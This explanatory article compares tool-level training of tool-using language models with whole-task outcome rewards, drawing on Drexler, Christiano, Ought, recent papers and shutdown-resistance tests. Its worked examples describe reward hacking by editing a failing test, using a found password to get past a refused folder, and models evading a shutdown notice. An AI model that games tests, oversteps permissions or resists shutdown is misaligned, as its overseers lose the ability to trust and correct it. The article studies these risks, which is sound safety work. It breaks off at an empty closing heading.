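# Training AI components on single tool calls to keep goal pursuit out of them

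## What is tool-level training meant to keep out of a model?

Many AI products connect a language model to ordinary software. The model can write a tool call, which is a structured request that names an outside program, such as a search engine or a database, and supplies the arguments it needs. The program returns its answer as text, which becomes part of the model's input. Developers improve such models by scoring their practice attempts, and they can score either the result of the whole job or each tool call by itself. Scoring each call by itself is tool-level training. It interests people who work on AI safety because it might yield a model that does its own piece of work well without steering how the larger job turns out.

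For example, a customer might tell a software repair service that an export button writes dates in the wrong format. The service has to find the faulty file, write a patch (a small change to the code) and run tests (short programs that check whether the code behaves correctly). Three separate models could do these jobs, or one model could do all of them under different instructions. A model that does one bounded part of the work is called a component. The orchestrator decides which component runs next and on what input. It can be a person, a plain program with a few if-then rules, or another model. A single model can also fill every role, so that it searches, edits, runs the tests, reads the failures and decides what to do about them.

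### Two ways to reward the same work

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, and a scoring procedure gives the attempts numbers, called rewards. A training algorithm uses these rewards to adjust the model's internal parameters so that the kinds of output that scored well become more likely. The rewards go to the algorithm, not the model, so an animal working for food is a poor comparison. Scoring usually stops when training ends, and the model continues to work without it.

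A trajectory is the whole sequence of tool calls and responses in a task. Suppose the date bug takes seven tool calls to repair. The model searches the code for "date" and gets forty files, then searches for "export" and gets three. It opens one of the three, writes a patch and runs the tests. One test fails, so the model revises the patch and runs the tests again, and they all pass.

With an outcome reward, the developer scores the whole trajectory, giving it 1 if the bug is repaired and 0 otherwise. In the simplest version of the method, all seven calls share the credit, including the useless first search. Over thousands of attempts, this undeserved credit tends to cancel out, because pointless searches turn up in failed attempts too. Training reinforces whatever raises the chance of a good final score.

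Tool-level training scores each call separately. For the file-finding step, the developer can use old bugs whose cause is already known and check whether the component names the right file. A reviewer can score the patch by reading it, before anyone runs it. The test-running step is scored as correct if the call names the right test command with valid arguments. None of these scores depends on whether the customer's export button ends up working.

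The two schemes differ in horizon, which is how far ahead an event can be and still affect the score of the present step. Under the outcome reward, six later calls can change the credit given to the opening search, whereas no later call can change it under tool-level training.

Scoring single calls rather than whole trajectories matters most when a shortcut exists. At the sixth call, the model might leave its faulty patch alone and edit the failing test so that it no longer checks dates. The tests then pass. If the developer measures "repaired" by passing tests, the trajectory scores 1, and training makes test-editing more likely next time. This is reward hacking, which means scoring well through behaviour the designer did not want. A reviewer who marks the sixth call alone sees a request to rewrite a test that nobody asked to change, and can mark it down. The reviewer may miss the problem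 or even like the edit, but the passing test run at call seven no longer counts toward the edit's score.

### Finishing, persisting, and looking past the task

Editing a test to make it pass is an example of goal pursuit, which means choosing actions for their effect on a later result and adapting when obstacles arise. This definition covers only behaviour, so it leaves open whether a model has anything like desires. It also suggests a way to detect goal pursuit, by changing a later step and checking whether the model's current action changes too. For example, a file-finder is probably pursuing the repair if its answers shift towards files that are easy to patch, and is not pursuing it if it gives the same answer whether or not anyone will go on to write a patch.

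A person who fixes bugs for a living finishes the job, works around difficulties, and has reasons for doing it that go beyond the job, such as paying next month's rent. These traits occur together in people, but software can have some without the others.

A component can complete a task without pursuing a goal. For example, a patch-writing component takes a bug report and a file and returns a patch. It can do this extremely well and still have no response to obstacles, because its work doesn't involve a series of steps toward a goal that could be blocked.

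A persistent model keeps working on a task when something goes wrong. If the search tool returns an error, it reads the files one by one or writes its own search script, while a component without persistence passes the error to the orchestrator and stops. Customers like persistence, and a service that gave up at every error would be close to useless unless the orchestrator made up for it. But if all that counts is getting past the obstacle, a deliberate restriction can look much like a broken tool. The same persistence can then lead a model to open a locked folder with a colleague's password that it found in a settings file.

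Tool-level training is also meant to keep a model from acting for the sake of results beyond its task. A model that has fixed the date bug, or could fix it, might put effort into something useful only afterwards, such as storing copies of credentials for later jobs or writing the patch so that the model itself is harder to replace. The most serious worries about advanced AI concern this kind of behaviour. It need not come with visible persistence. A model with goals beyond its current task might do every repair impeccably, because good work keeps it running.

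Tool-level training is meant to preserve task completion while deliberately giving up some of each component's persistence. Developers never reward a component for overcoming obstacles across a long stretch of work, and they hope this also keeps the model from pursuing results beyond the task. That hope raises an empirical question about what training does to models, as well as an older theoretical one.

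### Drexler's bounded services

Much of the theory comes from K. Eric Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), a technical report from the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford. Drexler proposed thinking of AI as a growing collection of services, including the service of building new services, whereas writers on AI risk had mostly pictured a very capable AI as a single agent with a goal and the means to reshape the world around it. He wrote that a service typically delivers "bounded results with bounded resources in bounded times". His standard example is machine translation. A translation system may draw on very wide knowledge of the world, but it only turns one string of text into another.

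Drexler (2019) compares the two pictures in workshop slides from January of that year. In the agent picture, the system evaluates its actions by a global utility function, which ranks the ways the whole world could go, and its default goals include resources and autonomy. In the service picture, the system evaluates its actions by the objective of the task.

The argument that the difference matters starts from two claims in the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*. One is the orthogonality thesis, which holds that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal. People often use it to warn that a highly intelligent machine might have appalling aims. Drexler uses it to argue that such a machine can also have a very small goal, such as translating a single sentence.

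Bostrom's other claim is instrumental convergence. A wide range of final goals would give an agent reason to adopt the same few subgoals, because these help with nearly everything:

- preserving itself
- keeping its goals unchanged
- becoming more intelligent
- improving its technology
- acquiring resources

But that wide range does not include all final goals. Drexler notes that Bostrom's own discussion includes the condition that the agent's final goals concern the future. Google's translation system does not meet this condition, because its task ends with the sentence it is translating, and making the system more intelligent would not lengthen the task. Drexler concludes that for work of bounded scope and duration, pursuing the long-term subgoals would waste resources and bring no net benefit.

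The patch-writing component, for example, might have thirty seconds and a fixed allowance of computing power, and be judged on the patch it returns. Seizing an extra server would use up part of that time. Protecting itself against being switched off tomorrow would use up more, without improving today's patch. Both would make the component worse at writing patches. Drexler adds that a developer who optimizes hard for a bounded objective, and penalizes the system for the resources it uses, should expect off-task planning to shrink, much as a car built purely for racing ends up unable to carry passengers.

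People also want large tasks done, and he argues that large services can be broken down into bounded tasks at every level. These tasks include asking users what they want, choosing and configuring the systems that will provide it, supplying those systems with resources, checking quality and upgrading the software. He finds it hard to name a human goal that would be easier to serve another way, except one that is explicitly about optimizing the world.

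The argument needs "bounded" to mean limited in time and means, because a narrow subject is not enough. In the report, Drexler recalls a remark made around 1990 by Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, that playing the best possible game of chess sounds like a narrow goal, yet turning every accessible resource into chess-playing machinery would serve it. "Make the tests pass" is narrow in the same way, whereas "Return a patch within thirty seconds, using only this file" limits both time and means.

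A second gap matters more for training. Drexler's reasoning concerns what would be worthwhile for a system that optimizes a bounded objective and nothing else, but training a model on bounded tasks does not by itself guarantee such a system. In his own account of reinforcement learning, he insists that rewards guide the training process and are not things the trained system seeks. The system's aims, if it has any, depend on what training produced. This eases the worry about a machine obsessed with its score, but it also means that a reward with narrow limits doesn't automatically give the model an aim with the same limits.

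He also did not think that services were inherently safe. He describes a reinforcement-learning system that can read and write to the internet and whose objective is to move as much money as possible into certain accounts. He asks what it might do to the news, or to a power grid, to profit from a bet on falling prices. He warns too that services joined together could develop unintended agent-like behaviour, and he leaves the conditions for avoiding it to further study.

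### Why tool-level training is the stricter proposal

This does not rule out outcome rewards. Drexler has a chapter arguing that end-to-end reinforcement learning, in which a whole system learns from the final result without separate training for its parts, fits the services picture, and he treats it as a useful tool for making a service. He still expects broad systems to work better when developers build them from focused competencies. For example, a driving system trained only on roads may have a poor model of children chasing balls, which are rare there and common in playgrounds.

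By his standard, the repair service can learn from repaired bugs, because each bug is a bounded task with a budget of calls and a clear end. Tool-level training also forbids rewarding any call within that task for the results of a later call.

The extra strictness of scoring each call separately seems more justified for a repair that takes three hundred calls over a day than for one that takes seven. The longer repair is still bounded in scope, resources and time, but it leaves plenty of room to meet obstacles and get round them, and an outcome reward would favour whatever got round them. Drexler gives no numbers for these limits, so they can loosen as developers hand over longer jobs. A rule that ties each score to a single call does not loosen in that way, though someone still has to decide how much work one call may contain. A single call that asks a component to rewrite an entire program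 would comply with the rule but largely defeat its purpose.

### Judging the action, or judging what came of it

The idea that an overseer might judge actions directly, without waiting for their results, predates Drexler's report. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, described "approval-directed agents" in 2014. He later wrote in Arbital's *Abstract approval-direction* that such an agent picks the action *a* that maximizes V(*a*), the extent to which the human operator would, upon reflection, consider *a* a good action. He contrasted this with a goal-directed design, in which the builders write down a utility function U and the agent maximizes it.

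In the repair service, a goal-directed model would edit the test if that led to the highest U, whereas an approval-directed model would edit it only if the operator, after thinking it over, would approve. The system still uses foresight, since the operator may approve of a search because it is likely to lead to the faulty file. But that foresight is now part of the operator's judgement, which the model has to match.

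Christiano acknowledged that an approval-directed chess player makes the moves its overseer thinks are good, which may not be the good moves, so its decisions are limited by whichever of the two is the weaker player. But he expected mistakes to be milder. An overseer who rated actions carelessly would get a careless agent, while a badly written goal could produce one that worked against its users. He also saw that a system might use goal-directed reasoning internally to predict approval. He proposed having the overseer's approval govern the internal steps as well, though this is hard to build.

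Approval-direction is a rule for how a finished agent chooses, whereas tool-level training is a rule for how a developer computes scores. A developer could follow the training rule exactly and still get a model that isn't approval-directed. Under both rules, an action is judged by looking at the action itself.

Ought, the organisation behind the research assistant Elicit, brought the idea closer to present-day machine learning in April 2022 with *Supervise Process, not Outcomes*, which places systems on a spectrum. At one end, people break a task into steps they understand and supervise each step directly. At the other, developers optimize the whole system and supervise only its final results. One example, a question-answering system built by process, is nearly a tool-calling model. Ought would train one network to turn questions into web searches, another to pull relevant extracts from the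 results, and a third to shorten long answers, each on human demonstrations or feedback for that step alone. A halfway version, illustrated by OpenAI's web-browsing model WebGPT, keeps the steps but lets the system learn whichever search queries lead to highly rated final answers. Only the first version counts as tool-level training, although the steps look the same from outside in both.

Dividing a system into components does not keep their roles separate if one final score trains them all. MuZero, a system that plays Go, chess and shogi at expert level, has a part that resembles a model of how the game unfolds. But its developers trained all the parts jointly to maximize reward, so, as Ought points out, that part need not represent the game in any way a person could interpret. Similarly, if the repair service's file-finder and patch-writer learn together from repaired bugs, the finder may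 come to output whatever tends to make the patch-writer succeed, instead of identifying the faulty file.

Ought gives two reasons for preferring process to outcomes. First, for some work, such as forecasts that run over decades, nobody can collect enough outcomes to train on. Second, the outcomes that are available are usually proxies that don't distinguish what is good from what only seems good, so a capable enough system will eventually find it easier to corrupt the measurement than to do the work. The post also places Drexler's services between process and outcomes on its spectrum, because their roles are clear but each service learns from outcomes.

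One reader objected in the comments that an engineer who knows what outcome a system was optimized for, and in what environment, can probably predict its behaviour and failures better than those of an equally capable human-written program with thousands of lines. Finding inputs that break the learned system is probably also easier to automate, the reader added. Because human supervision is scarce, it may do more good when used to specify the outcome better than when used to specify and improve complicated modular processes.

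This objection is strong for software repair, because a better test suite goes on catching bad patches in every later training run, while a human reviewer has to keep marking single calls. A suite that nobody could edit, with good coverage of dates, would have removed the shortcut at call six without any reviewer. As an answer to reward hacking, the objection seems at least as good as Ought's proposal wherever people can say precisely what a good outcome is. It does less to prevent goal pursuit, because even a flawless specification of "the bug is repaired" rewards a model for getting past whatever stands between it and the repair, including the locked folder, unless the specification also lists everything the model must leave alone.

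## How is a model trained on single tool calls or subtask outputs?

Tool-level training usually begins with records of finished jobs, called reference traces. For the repair service, a developer might collect a few thousand traces in which a person or a strong model fixed a bug, and treat each call as an example of what to do at that point. The developer splits every trace into single decisions, so the seven-call repair of the date bug becomes seven training examples. In the third example, the model is given the bug report, the first two searches and the files they returned, and has to write the next call. The reference answer is the call in the record, which opens one of the three files.

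*Synthetic Data Generation & Multi-Step RL for Reasoning & Tool Use* (Goldie, Mirhoseini and colleagues, 2025) cut traces in this way, turning each trace with *k* actions into *k* shorter ones that each end at a different action. *ResT* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) borrowed the procedure for a method that treats multi-turn tool use as a series of single-turn problems.

During training, the model reads the history up to one decision and writes several candidate calls, which differ because a language model picks its words partly at random. A scoring procedure can grade each candidate without running it, and the training algorithm uses the grades to update the model. The next example starts from the recorded history regardless of what the model just wrote, so a poor search in one example doesn't leave the model with the wrong files in the next. Later events can't affect a candidate's score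 because each example ends with that one call.

### Scoring a call against a reference

The strictest scoring rule is in *Klear-AgentForge* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), which describes a small tool-using model built at the Chinese company Kuaishou. A call earns 1 if its format is correct and its content, including the tool name, all parameters and every data field, exactly matches the reference. Otherwise it earns 0.

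The exact-match rule makes sense only when there is a single right call. If the reference call searches the code for "export" and the model searches for "export date", the model gets no reward, even if its search would have worked better. The Kuaishou team therefore applied the rule only to prompts with a known, fixed sequence of correct calls. They used it alongside whole-task rewards because so few complete attempts succeeded that those rewards were mostly zero. They did not test the rule separately, so we can't tell much about its effect from the finished model's benchmark scores.

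ResT gives partial credit. Its correctness score is

S = (r_name + r_para + r_value) / (1 + |G| + V)

where G is the set of reference calls and V is the number of argument values in them. The term r_name measures the overlap between the tool names the model used and those in the reference, r_para does the same for parameter names, and r_value counts the argument values that match exactly. For example, suppose the reference call runs the tests with two arguments, the suite "export" and a time limit of 60 seconds. A model that chooses the right tool, the right parameter names and the right suite but sets the limit to 30 seconds scores (1 + 1 + 1) / (1 + 1 + 2), or 0.75. Under the exact-match rule it would score 0. ResT combines this number with a separate score for format.

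A program can also check a call without a reference answer. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) proposes checks based on each operation's declared type, meaning the kinds of input it accepts and output it returns. These checks don't need human labels for each step, but on their own they would pass a well-formed request to open the wrong file.

### From scores to updates

The training algorithm needs to know which candidates to encourage, and a raw score doesn't settle that. A score of 0.75 is good if the other candidates scored 0.2 and poor if they scored 1. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a widely used algorithm, therefore compares attempts at the same problem. It gives each attempt an advantage:

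advantage = (score − group mean) / group standard deviation

A positive advantage makes the attempt more likely in future and a negative one makes it less likely.

Suppose the model writes four candidate calls for one decision and they score 1, 0, 0 and 1. The mean and standard deviation are both 0.5, so the advantages are +1, −1, −1 and +1. If all four had scored 0, every advantage would be zero and the model would learn nothing from the example. Partial credit helps because four imperfect calls will then usually have different scores.

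Suppose the developer uses an outcome reward instead. The model attempts the whole repair four times and succeeds once, so the scores are 1, 0, 0 and 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, which gives the successful trajectory an advantage of about +1.73 and each failure about −0.58. The algorithm then gives every step the advantage of its whole trajectory, as Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) explain in *SALT*. If the successful attempt went like the original repair of the date bug, its faulty first patch gets +1.73, the same as the revision that corrected it. A sensible search in a failed attempt gets −0.58.

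Wrong steps in successful trajectories and correct steps in failed ones are common. For *AgentProcessBench* (2026), Fan, Chen and colleagues had experts label 8,509 steps in 1,000 tool-using trajectories as helpful, neutral or wrong. In successful trajectories, between 3.8% and 14.0% of steps were wrong, depending on the set of tasks. In failed attempts at one set of tool-calling tasks, 64.3% of steps were correct.

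### What ResT achieved

Lin and colleagues trained on only about 4,000 samples. Their method changes GRPO to weight some parts of a response more than others. The format and tool names get the most weight early in training, and the arguments and the model's written reasoning gain weight later.

They tested the models on the multi-turn part of the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL), where a model must make a series of calls and passes if the simulated system ends up in the right state. The models were therefore tested on whole tasks after being trained on single decisions. The table shows the percentage of tasks that each version of four open Qwen3 models passed. "Imitation" means training the model to copy the reference calls.

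| Model | Before this training | Imitation | GRPO | ResT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 8.62 | 14.25 | 14.50 | 16.00 |
| Qwen3-4B-2507 | 48.00 | 43.00 | 41.62 | 50.38 |
| Qwen3-8B | 33.00 | 28.75 | 36.00 | 40.13 |
| Qwen3-14B | 36.62 | 28.12 | 38.88 | 44.25 |

ResT improved all four models. The headline gain of "up to 8.76%" is less impressive than it sounds, because it compares ResT with GRPO on the 4B model, which GRPO had made worse. With ResT, the 4B model scored 2.38 points higher than before training, which put it level with OpenAI's GPT-4o at 50.00. The other three models gained between 7 and 8 points. On API-Bank, another tool-use benchmark, ResT raised the 8B model's score from 63.32% to 70.69%, while GRPO raised it to 66.50%.

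A model can get much better at single tool calls and still fail almost every task that needs a series of them. After ResT training, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a smaller model from another family, passed 83.19% of one set of single-turn tests, up from 17.44%, but only 3.50% of the multi-turn tasks, up from 0. None of the baselines is described as trained on whole-task success, so these results don't show whether an outcome reward would have done better.

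### Copying calls and scoring subtasks

Imitation, or supervised fine-tuning, is the simplest form of tool-level training. Given the history, the algorithm raises the model's probability of producing the reference call, word by word, without sampling or scoring candidates. The calculation includes nothing that happens after the call, so the training signal has a horizon of one step.

The results of imitation vary a good deal. In the ResT experiments, it made three of the four models worse at multi-turn tasks. The Kuaishou team got much better results with far more data, including about 66,000 examples of software repair. After imitation alone, their 8B model solved 38.2% of SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software issues, compared with 8.0% for the released Qwen3-8B without extended reasoning. Reinforcement learning and a final step that merged several specialised models raised this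 only to 39.4%, so nearly all the improvement in software repair came from imitation.

One weakness of copying is that the expert's call may be only one of several good ones. In *PACT*, Du, Luo and colleagues (2026) address this by lowering the weight on copying tool calls from 0.8 towards 0.2 during training and copying less and less of the expert's reasoning. Developers can also train on comparisons, showing the algorithm two possible search queries for the same step and marking the better one. In *Reinforcement Learning Foundations for Deep Research Systems*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) object that this is myopic because it can't trace a later failure back to an earlier choice of query, but that limitation is the purpose of tool-level training.

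The developer can also score a subtask that takes several calls. The file-finder in the repair service might run several searches before returning a list of files, and the developer can score that list. If the real fix changed two files and the component returned those two and one other, it found every file it should have, and two-thirds of the files it returned were relevant. Here the component does run its tools, and the score depends on what they return. This is still a tool-level score as long as it ignores what the patch-writer later does with the files. However, the searches within the subtask share credit, so a larger subtask means a longer horizon.

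Among published systems, the search components of research assistants come closest to this kind of training. Li and colleagues describe StepSearch, which rewards each search for the new information it finds and penalizes repetition, and SearchExpert, whose reward depends on the quality of the evidence retrieved.

### Asking a judge

Many calls have no reference that a program can compare them with. A developer can then ask a person or another model whether the call was good, as Goldie and colleagues did. They had Gemma 2, an open model from Google, answer questions with a search engine or a calculator, and collected 50,000 trajectories from 10,000 factual questions and 37,500 from 7,500 school mathematics problems. They split these into single actions. In the reinforcement learning stage, the model wrote a new action for each recorded history, and Gemini 1.5 Pro rated the action using only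 the history before it and no answer key. In their notation, training maximizes the expected value of R(a|s), the rating of action *a* given the history *s*, with no term for anything after *a*.

The trained model's accuracy on whole questions from HotPotQA, which require facts from several Wikipedia passages, rose from 58.6% to 67.8% on a sample of 300. Training on HotPotQA alone also improved its performance on school mathematics by a relative 16.9%. This suggests the model learned something more general from the judge's ratings than which searches to run. The 2B and 9B versions of Gemma 2 improved on the kind of task they had trained on but didn't generalize in the same way.

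A rating given before the consequences occur is an approval reward, and its accuracy depends on the judge. Fan and colleagues tested 20 language models as judges on the steps their experts had labelled. The best, a version of Gemini 3 Flash, agreed with the experts on 81.6% of steps. It found the first wrong step, or correctly reported that there was none, in 65.8% of trajectories. The best open model scored 68.5% and 52.0% on these two measures. The models rated steps too favourably and had particular trouble with exploratory steps that neither helped nor harmed.

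Those judges also saw the complete trajectory, including everything after the step they were judging. Fan and colleagues note that the value of an exploratory step often becomes clear only later, such as when the agent uses what it found. A judge for tool-level training wouldn't see those later steps, so it would probably do worse. Training can then exploit the judge's mistakes. *VeriGate* (2026) warns that models optimized against a learned judge of steps can learn its systematic quirks and score well without reasoning any better.

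### How step scores came to depend on the ending

Scoring steps is an older practice in mathematics, where researchers call it process supervision. *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato and colleagues, 2022) compared it with scoring only the final answer. Outcome feedback needed fewer labels to produce correct final answers, but process feedback, or something that approximated it, helped produce correct reasoning steps. Uesato and colleagues generally recommended outcome feedback where a reliable and complete measure of success exists, and process feedback elsewhere.

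*AutoPRM* (2024) describes how annotators apply the labelling rule from that work. They read the problem, a standard solution and the model's attempt, then mark the first significant error, meaning a step that is wrong or that must be revised to reach a correct solution. They label every earlier step correct and every later step incorrect. A step's label can therefore depend on earlier steps but not on how the attempt ended.

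In *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), Lightman and colleagues used process supervision on a much larger scale. Their dataset, PRM800K, holds about 800,000 labelled steps from 75,000 solutions, according to Fan and colleagues. Lightman's team used such labels to train a process reward model, which scores steps. *PRO-Step* (2026) credits the team with first showing that checking solutions with such a model improves mathematical reasoning.

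Labels on that scale are expensive, so researchers later looked for ways to produce them automatically. PRO-Step names two such systems from 2024, OmegaPRM and Math-Shepherd. The basic technique is to stop a solution after some step, have a model finish it many times, and see how often it reaches the right answer. If six of eight continuations succeed, the step gets a score of 0.75. Developers then train a process reward model to predict these scores.

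A process reward model trained on continuations scores a single step immediately, as Gemini did for Goldie and colleagues, but its score predicts final success. If the component being trained edits the failing date test and every continuation from there passes, the edit gets a perfect score. A component trained on these scores learns to choose calls that make later success likely, even though each update uses only the score for the current call.

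This has become a natural approach for tool-using agents, because it is often unclear whether a single action is correct. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* notes that step correctness for agents "must be estimated from eventual outcomes". Repeated continuations are not necessary, because developers can derive implicit step rewards from outcome labels alone if the reward model has a suitable form, as *BioPRM* (2026) notes.

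### Telling a short horizon from a long one

A step-level reward is therefore not necessarily short-horizon. A developer can test whether it is by holding a call and its history fixed, changing what happens afterwards, and checking whether the call's training signal changes. The signal stays the same under reference matching, and also when a judge sees only the history and rates the call on its merits. It changes when scores are calculated from the ending, so those scores should not count as tool-level training even when every step gets its own number. The process reward model trained on continuations is a harder case because, once trained, it gives the same score whatever happens next. Instead, the developer has to apply the test to its labels, which would have been different if the continuations had ended differently.

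Splitting trajectories into separate examples does not by itself shorten the horizon. According to *TAPO* (2026), recent methods usually train on each step as an independent sample but assign it the advantage computed for the whole trajectory. Their training files might differ from ResT's only in the scores.

Feng, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Group-in-Group Policy Optimization for LLM Agent Training*, use a more precise form of outcome-derived credit. Their method, GiGPO, looks for moments when several attempts at a task reached the same situation, such as the same page of search results in a web shop, and compares what the model did next. The score of an action at step *t* is its discounted return,

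R_t = r_t + γ·r_(t+1) + γ²·r_(t+2) + …

where each *r* is the reward at one step and γ is a number no greater than 1 that makes distant rewards count for less.

In their example, a shopping agent clicks on the wrong item, goes back, clicks on the right one and succeeds. In another attempt, it goes from the same results page to the next page and never finds the item. GiGPO ranks the right click first, the wrong click second and going to the next page last. Suppose γ is 0.9 and the reward of 1 arrives with the right click, two steps after the wrong one. The returns are 1, 0.81 and 0, and the advantages within this group are about +0.91, +0.48 and −1.39. The wrong click still gets a positive advantage because the agent recovered from it. GiGPO adds this step-level advantage to the usual one for the whole trajectory. Feng and colleagues report gains over GRPO of more than 12% on ALFWorld, a simulated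 household, and more than 9% on WebShop, a simulated online store.

SALT starts from the trajectory advantages and averages them wherever different attempts took the same step. For example, if all four attempts at the date bug opened with the same search, that search gets the average of one +1.73 and three −0.58s, which is zero. This seems right, since a step common to every attempt can't explain why one of them succeeded. A step that occurred in only one attempt keeps its original advantage, so if only the successful attempt edited the failing test, that edit keeps its +1.73. Li and colleagues describe these step-level advantages as "derived solely from outcome rewards". SALT raised a small model's success rate from 81.8% to 85.2% on ALFWorld and from 72.2% to 74.7% on WebShop.

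Reference matching can also fail the test if the algorithm adds up the matches. PACT scores the calls in each turn by their similarity to reference calls. It then gives each turn the discounted sum of its own score and all later ones, with γ at 0.9, and averages the resulting advantage with one for the whole trajectory. If a wrong call scores 0 and the next two calls match perfectly, the wrong call's return is 0 + 0.9 + 0.81, or 1.71, while a perfect call followed by two failures has a return of only 1. The model therefore learns to make calls that set up good matches later, which is a long-horizon skill, even though each turn is scored only on its own calls.

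### Where the references come from

Even if a developer removes later results from every score, those results can still affect the training data. Most reference traces come from finished jobs, and developers often keep a trace because the job succeeded. PACT keeps an expert's trajectory only if the final answer, or the last tool result, agrees with the known answer. The instructions tell the expert, a much larger model, to correct any call that fails and to "continue until you arrive at an answer". Du and colleagues then divide the expert's reasoning into categories for the smaller model to copy, including reflection on failure and fallback plans. The single-step training data therefore contains the persistence that tool-level training is supposed to leave out.

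Repeatedly training on only the successful traces is a slow form of outcome training, as an invented example shows. Suppose a teacher model attempts 100 repairs in which the system refuses it access to a folder. It works around the refusal in 20 of them, and 12 of those succeed. It respects the refusal in the other 80, and 24 of those succeed. A developer who keeps only the successes has 36 traces, 12 of which contain a workaround. The share of traces with a workaround has risen from 20% to 33%, even though no call was rewarded for what came after it. If a model copies these traces faithfully and becomes the teacher for another round, the share rises to 50%, and then to 67% in the round after that.

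A single round of filtering is still much weaker than an outcome reward. It can favour only tricks that the teacher already used, whereas reinforcement learning on whole tasks can also favour those the component discovers. How much filtering matters in practice depends partly on whether developers need it, and the evidence on that is mixed. Goldie and colleagues compared traces filtered by outcome, traces in which a judge had found every step reasonable, traces that passed both filters, and unfiltered traces. Their reinforcement learning worked best with data that the judge had approved step by step, whether or not the final answer was right. Imitation, whose calculations have the shortest horizon, depended more on knowing the outcome, because it needed traces with correct answers to do well.

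More encouragingly, the Kuaishou team found that removing software repair traces whose patches failed the tests made a negligible difference at their scale. They had already removed traces that did not end in a patch ready to submit. If the result holds more widely, a repair service could skip the test filter, which favours successful workarounds.

Some references avoid the problem because they record a fact about the task, such as which file contained the bug. The file may be on record only because someone once fixed the bug, but the answer doesn't depend on how persistent that person was. Calls copied from a teacher are a bigger problem, even without a filter. A teacher that learned from whole-task rewards may habitually work around refusals, and reference matching would teach the component to do the same by scoring each such call as correct. The developer would have to remove those calls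 or have a judge mark them down, and someone would have to decide in advance which kinds of persistence are unwelcome.

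## Does rewarding whole tasks build goal pursuit into a model?

Giving up outcome rewards makes sense as a safety measure only if those rewards produce goal pursuit. The argument that they do starts from the fact that training reinforces whatever the model did in its successful attempts. When the tasks vary widely, these attempts share little subject matter, but they do share general habits, such as trying again after a failure, obtaining missing files and permissions, and removing obstacles. A model with these habits may use them where nobody wants it to. A stronger version of the argument adds that the habits could turn into goals that extend beyond the task, such as staying switched on.

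An invented example shows how the habits could arise. Suppose a model attempts a repair ten times, and each time the system refuses it access to a folder it needs. In five attempts it stops and reports the refusal, which scores 0. In the other five it finds a way into the folder, and three of those attempts repair the bug. Under GRPO, which compares attempts at the same problem, each success gets an advantage of about +1.53 and each failure about −0.65. The average advantage is therefore about +0.65 for getting round the refusal and −0.65 for stopping. The numbers would be the same for a spreadsheet task or a hotel booking, so training reinforces getting round refusals wherever doing so sometimes leads to success. The customer may well have preferred the model to stop, but stopping scores 0 unless the developer counts it as a success.

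This arithmetic doesn't show what the model learns. It might learn to get round refusals in general, or only that one settings file contains a password. Experiments are needed to find out which, and whether the habit then appears outside training. The claim about goals beyond the task is mostly conjecture, although one theorem seems to support it.

### The shutdown theorem

Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, considered a trained agent that meets a new situation in which it can either shut down or carry on. Earlier theorems had shown that most possible reward functions favour gaining power, but developers don't choose reward functions at random. Krakovna and Kramar therefore looked only at goals that fit the training, under which everything the agent did on the training data was optimal.

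Many different goals can fit the same training. In the video game CoinRun, researchers trained an agent on levels where the coin was always at the far end. "Reach the coin" and "reach the end" fitted the training equally well. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and ran to the end.

Training also doesn't determine the value a goal assigns to situations the agent never visited. For any goal that fits the training and makes shutting down the best choice in the new situation, we can construct another by swapping the value of being shut down with the value of some other unvisited state that the agent could reach and keep returning to. The altered goal fits the training just as well, but it makes carrying on the better choice, because the agent can collect the higher value many times but can be shut down only once.

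The swap works only if later visits count for enough. Krakovna and Kramar measure this with a discounted count of visits,

V = the expected sum of γ^(t−1) over every step *t* at which the agent is in that state

where γ is the discount factor, and they need V to be greater than 1. For example, if the agent reaches the state on its third step and can then stay there, V is γ²/(1 − γ). With γ at 0.9, V is 8.1 and the swap works. With γ at 0.5, V is only 0.5. At γ = 0, where only the next step counts, V can't exceed 1 for any state, so the theorem doesn't apply.

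If *n* states meet the condition, every goal that favours shutdown has *n* counterparts that favour avoiding it, so at least n/(n+1) of the goals that fit the training lead the agent to avoid shutdown. With nine such states, the share is at least 90%.

Krakovna and Kramar list the simplifying assumptions behind this result:

- the agent learns a goal during training
- training picks that goal at random from those that fit
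- there are finitely many states and actions
- no state has a negative value
- the discount factor is high
- the agent can't get from the new situation back to any state it saw in training

The theorem describes what an agent would probably do if it had a far-sighted goal. It doesn't show that outcome rewards produce such a goal, which the case against them has to establish. The theorem also relies heavily on the assumption that the goal is chosen at random. Language models are trained on a vast amount of text in which programs stop when told to, so they may learn a compliant goal more easily than a resistant one, even if few possible goals are compliant.

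### Models that kept working after a shutdown warning

In 2025 Palisade Research, a non-profit that tests AI systems for dangerous behaviour, put language models in roughly the situation that the theorem describes. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026), an independent analysis, describes the design. The models answered a series of questions, using a command to fetch each new one. Partway through, they received a notice that using the command again would run a script to shut them down. Palisade's researchers counted a model as resisting if it still answered later questions, which some leading models did.

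*Revisiting the shutdown problem* accepts that some leading systems may already resist shutdown in some situations. But it treats most of the other models' results as possible evidence against widespread resistance. It also distinguishes this finding from the much stronger claim that future systems will resist shutdown when the result would be an existential catastrophe.

People also disagree about why the models resisted shutdown. Google DeepMind's interpretability team examined the reasoning that Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote in Palisade's test and concluded, in *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?*, that the model was misguidedly trying to finish the questions, which it took to be its main job. When the team stated in the prompt that complying with shutdown took priority, the model stopped resisting.

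This is a good reason not to read the tests as evidence of a survival drive, but it doesn't rule out goal pursuit. A model that avoids shutdown in order to answer more questions is adapting to an obstacle for the sake of a later result. A repair model with the same habit might treat the end of its permitted working time as another obstacle to get past. Still, one clear instruction overrode the habit in this test. Writing an instruction takes far less work than redesigning training, but someone has to foresee the obstacle.

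The tests can't show where the habit came from, because each model's developer had already trained it with some mixture of human text, imitation and rewards.

### The Hugging Face incident

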